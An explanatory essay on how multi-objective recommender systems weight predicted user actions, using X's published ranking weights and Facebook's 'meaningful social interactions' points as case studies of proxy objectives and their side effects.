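# Setting the weights in multi-objective recommender systems, and the problem of proxy objectives

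## How a recommender turns many predictions into one ranking

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, and puts them in order. Social feeds, video apps and online shops all depend on one. Usually, a machine-learning model first predicts how the person would react to each item, such as whether they would like it, reply to it, keep watching or report it. The system then multiplies each prediction by a number, called its weight, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes this as the typical scheme in widely used recommenders. Engineers still build on it; *SurvEval* (2026), a paper on judging whole ranked lists, gives each prediction a "manually specified importance weight".

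The weights may take up only a few lines of configuration, but they determine what the whole system optimizes for. Data on who liked and replied to what is not enough to establish how many likes a reply is worth. The weighted sum also leaves out what a company or its users care about most, such as whether people will still be glad to have the app a year from now. It includes only predicted actions, which may or may not correlate with those outcomes.

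### One feed request

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. In August 2026 it also published the parameters that weight the signals, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The documentation for an earlier release, in May, describes what happens each time a user opens the "For You" feed (X, 2026).

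First the system looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts they recently engaged with. Then it gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search of everyone else's posts; a model turns the user and each post into lists of numbers, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walk-through of X's August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a request at the image-sharing site Pinterest starts from about 2,000 candidates.

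Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's history and the candidate posts and predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each post. Eleven of these actions are more or less welcome, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author and dwelling (pausing on the post). The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. According to the interpretation in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model was making about sixty predictions per post by August. Each user action the system predicts this way is called a signal.

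Each prediction in the sum is the chance that a particular user will act on a post in some way, such as replying to it, not a count of the replies the post already has. The same post can therefore get very different scores for two people at the same moment.

The system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds the results, and then adjusts the total. X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so the raw score cannot account for an author who already has three posts near the top. A later step therefore lowers the scores of repeated authors' posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*'s reading of the August code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system then sorts the posts by score, takes the top 50, runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts, and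 shows 35. Small differences in score matter near the top because, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed.

A recommender uses scores mainly to sort posts, so doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made this point about Twitter, which at the time multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the tweet, and only Twitter could know how large it was.

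### The weighted sum

Before the adjustments, the score is

score(item) = Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ(item)

where pⱼ(item) is the prediction for signal j, for this user and this item, and wⱼ is the weight of that signal. The sum runs over all the signals. Actions that the platform wants to avoid get a negative weight. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order as it was, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

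This example uses three invented posts and three signals. In both versions of the feed, a like has weight 1 and a report has weight −10. A reply has weight 2 in one version and 10 in the other.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 2 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a garden | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.21 (first) | 0.29 (third) |
| Question about night trains | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.17 (second) | 0.49 (second) |
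| Insult to a rival club's fans | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.12 (third) | 0.76 (first) |

The insult's score in the first version is 1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.08 − 10 × 0.010 = 0.12. In the second version the reply term grows from 0.16 to 0.80 and the insult goes to the top. The predictions are the same in both versions; the order has turned upside down because one weight changed. It also turns quite suddenly. At a reply weight of 3.2 the garden still leads and the insult is last, and at 3.4 the insult leads and the garden is last. (The numbers here happen to put the crossings close together. In a pool of thousands of posts they would be spread out, and some posts would beat others at any reply weight.)

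The report weight of −10 takes only 0.10 off the insult's score, because even that post has just a one in a hundred chance of drawing a report from this user. With the reply weight at 10, the report weight would have to be more negative than about −62 to send the insult back to the bottom. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds the same reasoning in the comments of X's code. An action's influence on a feed depends on its weight multiplied by the typical size of its predictions. Outsiders rarely see those predictions, so a list of weights is a poor guide to what drives the feed.

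A well-known instance of the formula came out through a leak. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal TikTok document written for the company's employees. It contained this equation:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Gizmodo quotes the document's warning that the equation is "highly simplified", and the Times did not define the letters. The explainer *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as a model's predictions and V as the value the company puts on each action, which would make V a weight. Playtime has an E because it is an amount of time, not a yes-or-no event. The model estimates how long the user will watch, and the weight applies to each unit of that time.

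Online shops also use a weighted sum. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) ranks products by the predicted chances of a click, an addition to the cart and a purchase, plus a term for how well the product fits the search query. The four weights sum to one, so raising the weight on clicks while holding those on cart additions and purchases fixed lowers the weight on relevance by the same amount. Some designers replace the sum altogether. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) uses a neural network to compute the final score from the predictions for purchases, comments, long views, likes and follows.

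### Prediction, weight and value

Suppose the football insult reaches the top of someone's feed, and that this is a bad result. The error could have occurred in several places, and each would need a very different fix.

The model may have overestimated this user's chance of replying to such a post, predicting 8% when the true figure was 0.1%. Engineers can detect that kind of error by comparing predictions with what users went on to do, and they can reduce it with more data or a better model. Alternatively, the prediction may have been right and the reply weight too high. A better model would not help then, because it would only show insults more reliably to the people most likely to answer them. Or the user may have replied as predicted and later wished they had never seen the post. In that case the signal is the problem, because the reply was poor evidence that the user valued the post.

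Milli and colleagues define the value-faithfulness of an action as how much more likely a user is to take it on an item they value than on one they do not. By value they mean what the user would think of the item on reflection, as opposed to an immediate, automatic preference. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of the headlines whose articles they would value and on 25% of the others, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the same person likes 10% of the articles they value and 1% of the rest, the gap is 9 points. Likes are much rarer than clicks in this example, but they better separate the articles the person values from the rest. However, a model has fewer examples of rare actions to learn from, and companies have often preferred more plentiful data. Milli and colleagues recount that Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on the ratings they gave, because there was so much more viewing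 data.

Some of the confusion arises because engineers also use the word "weight" for how much each kind of prediction error counts during training. Designers must decide this when one model learns to predict likes, clicks and watch time together. *ReAlign* (2026), which proposes a method for reordering lists of items, has the model learn these training weights automatically, so that noisier signals count for less. It keeps them separate from the business importance weights used in the ranking. Training weights affect how accurate each prediction is, but they don't determine how many likes a reply is worth. Zhou and colleagues write that staff at Pinterest can change the ranking weights without retraining the prediction model, which makes those weights the main way to adjust the ranking when the company's priorities shift.

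### What the signals stand in for

A recommender that used a single signal, such as clicks, would be simpler and need no weights. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, but people click before they have seen the item, so a creator (any person or organisation that publishes items and competes for rank) can win clicks with the title alone. According to Milli and colleagues, YouTube tried to curb clickbait titles by putting less emphasis on views and more on explicit reactions such as likes and dislikes.

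Time spent is harder to fake than a click, though a video's creator can still keep people watching by delaying what the title promised until the last minute. People also spend time looking at things they would never endorse. Narayanan argued in 2023 that ranking by this involuntary attention amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking", and he welcomed that the formula Twitter had just published did not appear to include a prediction of dwelling. By May 2026, X's list of predicted actions included dwelling.

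Using several signals together gives some protection against misleading titles. Such a title still gains clicks, but the post gets fewer likes and viewers are more likely to mark it "not interested", which lower any score that includes those terms. Creators can still adapt to the combined score as they adapted to clicks, but doing so takes more work.

Each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. A click on an article, for instance, is a proxy for interest in it. The long-run goal is what the ranking should achieve over months, such as keeping users on the service, satisfying them, or improving their lives. A ranking can serve one of these goals at the expense of another; for example, people sometimes keep returning to an app they wish they used less.

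The leaked TikTok document shows how much a recommender's goals can differ from the signals in its formula. It gives the company's "ultimate goal" as growth in daily active users, which it pursues through retention (users coming back) and time spent per visit, according to a newsletter report that Carrigan (2021) quotes in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*. Smith lists four goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. By contrast, the formula contains likes, comments, playtime and plays.

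A platform does not predict the long-run goal and rank by that, partly because the outcome is delayed. A user who drifts away in March has already scrolled past thousands of posts, and it is very hard to tell which of them contributed. Quitting is also much rarer than clicking, so a model has few examples to learn from, and none for a post published ten minutes ago. Some of what matters is also missing from the data. The platform can learn whether someone would say on reflection that an evening's scrolling was time well spent only by asking, and on most evenings it does not ask most people.

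Platforms optimise proxies, which exposes them to Goodhart's law. The law says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. If a news site starts ranking articles by clicks, for example, writers put their effort into headlines, and clicks become a weaker sign that an article is interesting. Theorists have since proved precise versions of the law for particular settings.

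The standard way to find out whether a change of weights helps is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Zhou and colleagues used such tests on Pinterest's home feed to compare its existing ranking with one that picks new weights for each request. The new ranking increased successful sessions, which they call a core metric of user engagement, by 0.13%. This is a fairly modest gain, a successful session is itself a proxy, and a test that lasts a few weeks cannot show the effects of a year under the new weights. Even so, Milli and colleagues report that employees rely heavily on A/B tests when they choose weights, along with user surveys and their own judgement.

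## How the weights are set by hand

When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the documentation explained how staff had set the weights (quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the formula). They first set the weights so that each signal contributed a nearly equal amount to the score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics, which they could do without shipping new code.

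The initial weights are chosen so that each signal contributes equally on average. Suppose the average predicted probability is 4% for a like and 0.2% for a reply (these figures are invented). The reply weight then has to be twenty times the like weight, say 10 against 0.5. These weights correct only for how rare each action is, and any preference the company has for replies or likes comes in with later adjustments. Twitter published only the final weights, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a weight is correction and how much is preference.

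### Proposing, testing and deciding

Milli and colleagues describe setting the weights through a mix of A/B tests, surveys and judgement. In rough outline, someone proposes a change, perhaps because a survey found that users were tired of arguments. An engineer sets up an A/B test of the new weights, and after a few weeks the team checks the results on a dashboard of metrics.

Suppose the team raises the reply weight from 5 to 6. In the test, replies rise by 2%, time spent by 0.3% and reports by 1%, with no detectable change in how many users return the following week. The formula doesn't determine whether this is a good trade. Someone has to decide how many extra replies would justify an extra report, which is much the same decision the team faced when setting the weights.

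Retention could help to settle it, but is hard to measure precisely enough. If 80% of users normally return the following week and the team wants to detect a rise to 80.1%, a common rule of thumb (16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.001²) calls for about 2.6 million users in each group. A large platform can run a test that large for one proposal, but not for every possible setting, since twenty weights with just three candidate values each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

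*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, but that there is no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments have to be large and long, so in practice they cover only a small part of the possible settings. Estimates from records of past behaviour are more precise but biased. People who get many replies in their feeds may differ in many ways from people who don't, and those differences are hard to adjust for credibly.

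Short-run engagement is much easier to move and to measure. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets to increase it. He also reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. I think this is decent evidence for ranking by engagement rather than by date, but it doesn't help a team choose between a reply weight of 5 and one of 6.

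Because staff change the weights so often, companies tend to store them apart from the code. Narayanan noted in a 2023 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code Twitter released did not include its formula, which Twitter had to publish separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 weights in the older Twitter repository, all with a default value of zero. Most can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, and the live values come from elsewhere. The same code has an option, off by default, that multiplies the weights by random factors that vary by user and day. Engineers could use this option to try many slightly different settings at once, though there is no way to tell from the code alone whether Twitter ever did.

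### The weights Twitter and X published

X released a new set of weights on 13 August 2026, more than three years after Twitter's first. The table below compares the two sets. The 2023 figures come from Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells scheduling software. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which simulates the spread of posts under Twitter's formula, uses the same weights for likes, retweets and replies. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same two negative weights.

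The fullest list of weights for 2026 is in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a note by the agency Foreground Digital. Where the two overlap, its figures match those that Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Signal | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
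| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Share by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Share by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Open the author's profile | 12, if the user then likes or replies | 0 |
| Open the post or conversation | 11, if the user then likes or replies; 10, if the user stays two minutes | 0.4 |
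| Watch a video | 0.005, for at least half of it | 0.05, for videos of ten seconds or more |
| Each second of dwelling | not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, with muting and blocking | −43.2 |
| Block the author | included above | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | included above | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 column shows the weights at only one point in time. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once soon after releasing it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote at the time that a reply was worth 27 retweets, but in the table it is worth 13.5. The center may have read the earlier version or confused retweets with likes, since a reply is worth 27 likes in the table.

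X then adjusts the sum in five steps, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces in order. First, if the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X squeezes the post's score into a narrow band just above zero. Such posts stay in order among themselves but rank below all the others. (Keeping scores positive also protects the later steps, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it.)

Next, X can lift one post to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions. X then applies the reduction for repeated authors, which has a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. The resulting percentages fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author already counted.

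Fourth, X applies the 0.75 multiplier to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Finally, X selects from roughly the top 150 posts to limit near-duplicates in the feed. A setting between 0 and 1, currently 0.65, determines how much weight a post's score gets relative to variety.

People also had to choose all of these numbers. X is not unusual in this respect. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms or context-dependent changes to the weights.

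### A change aimed at angry replies

X's staff increased the reply weight for users who follow each other. When X scores one user's original posts for the other, it adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, for a total of 20.

Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users through a browser extension and asked the users about their values. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, pointed to the heavy weight on replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions on the platform. People often reply to posts that anger them, and the system then shows them more of those posts.

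Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered on 18 August 2026 that this was no longer true. He agreed that the reply predictions had contributed most to the problem, and wrote that the company had given them a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before. The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight 4 times as large, not 15 times.

Raising a reply weight can reduce angry replies because posts compete for places. Suppose a friend's holiday post has a 2% chance of a reply and a stranger's insult has an 8% chance. On the reply terms alone, the friend's post scored 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 before the bonus, and the insult scored 5 × 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.30. With the bonus, the friend's post scores 0.40 and overtakes the insult, which still scores 0.30. The bonus also raises the score of an angry post by a friend.

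Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer doubted this based on their own feed, which is also weak evidence. Bier's post is much better evidence of why staff changed the weight than of how well the change worked.

### Why a weight is not an exchange rate

The weights apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to reports and likes already made. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to explain what the weights apply to.

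If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score. A report probability of about 0.011% cancels this, because 234 × 0.00011 is also about 0.025. So the report term can matter only if the model predicts that this viewer is unusually likely to report the post.

The comment in the code also states that reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. As a rough estimate, then, reports subtract on average less than 47% of what likes add to the score, even though the report weight is 468 times the like weight in magnitude.

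The same applies to copied links, which have a weight of 20. A 0.125% chance that the viewer copies the link adds as much as a 5% chance of a like. The misreading is hard to avoid. *X published the real rules of reach* sets out to correct it but then warns that one report "outweighs a big pile of likes", and the headline of Antipov's article translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like".

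Units also cause confusion. The weight on dwelling is only 0.004, but it applies to every predicted second. If the model's output enters the sum directly in seconds, a predicted stay of 6.25 seconds adds 0.025, again the same as a 5% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the way X normalises its predictions could change this arithmetic.

Antipov relays X's explanation that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. A group of users therefore does not subtract 234 points with each report it files, and reports from people who followed a link in a group chat should have little effect through the ranking formula. They might still affect a post through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

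### Weight times spread

The average size of a term is still not quite the right measure of its influence. A ranking depends on the differences between posts:

score(a) − score(b) = Σⱼ wⱼ × [pⱼ(a) − pⱼ(b)]

A signal affects the order only to the extent that its predictions vary between posts. If every candidate had the same predicted chance of being reported, the report term would lower all the scores equally and leave the order unchanged, however large its weight. A reasonable rough measure of a signal's influence is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its predictions among one viewer's candidates. The next table uses X's weights with invented standard deviations.

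| Signal | Weight | Spread of predictions | Weight × spread, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4 percentage points | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.020 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.03 points | 0.006 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002 points | 0.005 |

With these spreads, likes and replies have equal influence, and copied links have less than a third as much despite their far larger weight. The measure is rough partly because signals overlap. Posts that attract likes may also attract replies, in which case the two terms raise the scores of the same posts.

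The spread of each prediction also differs between people. Someone who never replies will have reply predictions close to zero for every post, so even a large change in the reply weight would hardly affect their feed.

Engineers can therefore change the ranking without changing a weight. A model trained on little information about who replies to what will predict something close to the average for every post. If engineers retrain it on better data, it can distinguish the posts a viewer will reply to from the rest, and its predictions spread out. Suppose the spread for replies doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 points. Replies then have twice the influence of likes in the example, as if someone had raised the reply weight from 5 to 10. To restore the old balance, engineers would have to halve the weight to 2.5.

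This makes it risky to compare the 2023 and 2026 columns. The reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5 while the like weight stayed at 0.5, but X also replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model's reply predictions vary more than the old model's did, replies could have kept all of their influence, so the lower weight isn't proof that X deliberately demoted them.

### Hand-set weights around a learned model

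X's own descriptions suggest that little in its system is still set by hand. According to Partridge, Elon Musk said in October 2025 that the company aimed to delete all heuristics within four to six weeks. Social Media Today reports that he later claimed the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November. X was a little more careful in its May 2026 documentation, writing that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system".

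Features are the inputs to the model. Engineers used to design many of them by hand, such as a count of how often two users had interacted. X's transformer instead learns what matters from the user's engagement history. The weights are applied after the model makes its predictions, so X could remove every hand-made feature and still have people decide how much a reply counts. The August release showed the weights they had chosen.

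### The case for setting weights by hand

One advantage of a hand-set formula is that people outside the engineering team can read it. A lawyer or a journalist can see that X predicts profile visits but gives them a weight of zero, and ask why. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that its engineers would consider code changes from the public, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An outsider could propose a reply weight of 4, for example, but without the predictions and an A/B test would have little idea how it would change anyone's feed.

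In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the list's large weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. He may well have been right, but some of that weight only makes up for how rarely people give such feedback.

Speed is a more straightforward advantage. Staff can change a number in a configuration file, test it on some users the same day, and change it back if the test goes badly. This is useful when a news event or a new kind of spam makes the current weights look wrong.

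People can also account for effects that none of the predictions cover. When X lifts a post by an unknown author, it displaces a post with a higher score. Any benefit comes months later, when the author is still posting, and no prediction about one viewer and one post includes that. The bonus for mutual follows is a similar case. X's staff judged that many of the predicted replies were angry, and they did not want a feed built around them. Better reply predictions would not have fixed this, because users really were writing angry replies.

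## Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook's staff had to decide how many likes a comment is worth, just as X's did. Facebook's choices between 2017 and 2021 are unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal files to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group of news organisations later obtained redacted copies. The files include the numbers staff chose, some of their reasons and test results, and a long argument about how to fix the scoring.

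### Five likes for an emoji

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") to the like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the next year its ranking algorithm began counting each reaction as five likes. The company wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so staff took it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

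Effort is a reasonable guide to how strongly someone responded to a post, but not to whether they were glad to see it. A person who taps "angry" on a report about a corrupt minister may want more such reports, while someone else may tap it because the post itself is vile. Facebook's weight counted both reactions as reasons to show more posts like these. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly told a user that they could use the angry reaction to show dislike, although doing so would lead Facebook to show them more such posts.

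Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced a message in which an employee asked early on whether the new weights would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A colleague replied that it was possible.

Merrill and Oremus found that Facebook also tended to set very high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. The multiplier for live video went as high as 600, and staff later wrote that this had helped several poor-quality videos go viral extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped it at 60. Such a weight works as a subsidy for people who make live videos, and it can be far higher than viewers' enjoyment would justify.

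### Choosing the points in a month

In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, and had little more than a month to decide what each kind of interaction was worth. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, Metz describes how they did it, drawing on an internal note of 21 December 2017. The final scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

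| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) gives the same points for everything except events, for which it lists 5 points for a reply to an invite and 30 for an RSVP. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video.

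Staff then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment "You people are all idiots" earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. A friend's like earned 1 point if the multiplier for friends was 1 (Metz does not give that multiplier).

Staff based the scale partly on surveys that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The final numbers match the answers only loosely. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the kind of interaction, yet the points for different kinds vary by a factor of 30, while the reported multipliers for closeness go no lower than 0.3. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with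 a few words of text still got the full 30 points.

The other main input was a set of experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. This is a decent way to learn what keeps people posting, but it reveals little about what they want to read. A comment may encourage its recipient as much as thirty likes would and still be tedious or unpleasant for everyone else who sees it. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

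### Well-being and falling engagement

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but presented this as an acceptable trade-off. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, promised to favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people".

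The internal files also record a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If that were true, and if comments were good evidence of well-being, raising comments would have served both the business and users' well-being.

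### The metric and the ranker

Facebook used MSI in two ways, and press accounts often run them together. One was as a metric, a count of interactions that had already happened, by which managers judged whether a change to the feed had succeeded:

MSI = Σ (points for an interaction × closeness of the two people)

The other was inside the ranker, the software that sorts posts by the usual weighted sum of predictions. The table of points above belongs to the metric. Merrill and Oremus describe their figures for the angry reaction as weights in the ranking algorithm, and these do not always match the metric's. They report that the ranker's weight fell from five likes to four during 2018, while the metric began that year at five. The directory of leaked files in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* has separate entries for changes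 to the metric and changes to the ranking.

MSI is sometimes used in both ways in the same plan. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook post, proposed removing one MSI prediction from the ranker and judging the change partly by its effect on MSI.

This makes it hard for a test to expose a bad set of points. Suppose a new version of the ranker shows more posts that start arguments. For every thousand views, it loses 100 likes between friends and gains 20 insulting comments between strangers, each at least five words long. With multipliers of 1 for friends and 0.3 for strangers, the metric changes by −100 + 20 × 30 × 0.3 = +80. The test counts everything correctly, and the team reports an improvement. To notice the problem, someone would have to look at a measure other than MSI, or change what MSI counts. Facebook's staff eventually made some changes to what it counts.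 One file in the directory concerns a plan to stop counting bullying, excessive comments and engagement bait (posts that beg for likes or comments).

### What Facebook measured in 2018

The change was mostly a success by the company's own metrics. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, comments were still falling, but more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz describes a November 2019 research note in which staff wrote that MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily users and revenue.

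The two accounts differ on how the time people spent changed. According to Hagey and Horwitz, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to the note Metz describes, they spent more time looking at the News Feed. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, or if the figures cover different periods, but neither article has enough detail to tell.

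The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India, and thought that recommending more video could make up for the loss. By the end of September they were mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

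Users were less pleased than these metrics suggested. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped. This is the best evidence in the files that the points had missed their goal, because the surveys measured users' opinions rather than clicks or comments. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how many users felt this way, and how many said the same under the old ranking. Staff may well have had such figures, since the directory lists a survey of a 2018 "holdout", which normally means a group of users a company keeps on an older version for comparison.

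The change had some benefits. Hagey and Horwitz cite a memo saying that people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that the posts were more trustworthy. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. Researchers at the company had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

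### Publishers and parties

Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose traffic, and many did. In the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. Facebook's ranking may not have caused all of each decline.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about which of his company's posts still did well. A list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled. His staff, he wrote, felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had an obvious interest in a different formula, but Facebook's own researchers took the complaint seriously. A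 memo that November reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the author found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers. (The pattern alone does not show that angry comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story can attract both.)

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had told the company something similar. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and said they felt trapped. According to a Facebook employee cited by Polskie Radio, extremist parties in several countries were happy with the new algorithm because it rewarded provocation.

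The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their attacks. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), includes an outside analysis by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, while a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. That fits the parties' complaint. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had apparently turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere, so his analysis neither confirms nor refutes the 80% estimate.

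Evidence from Spain has a similar weakness. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, according to the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence. Facebook changed its ranking in the middle of a national crisis that would have made people angrier anyway.

### Facebook's reply, and the question of cause

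Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed much of the coverage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company already ranked by likes, comments and shares. She said that a good deal of internal and external research had led to it, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch. In a memo to staff, *OUR POSITION ON POLARIZATION AND ELECTIONS*, the company argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in several other countries where many people use social media. Divisive posts also circulate on messaging apps such as WhatsApp that have no ranking.

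These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political polarisation. The company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were adapting to it. A country's polarisation could stay the same while its parties wrote nastier posts to get into the feed. The memo even concedes part of the mechanism, that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

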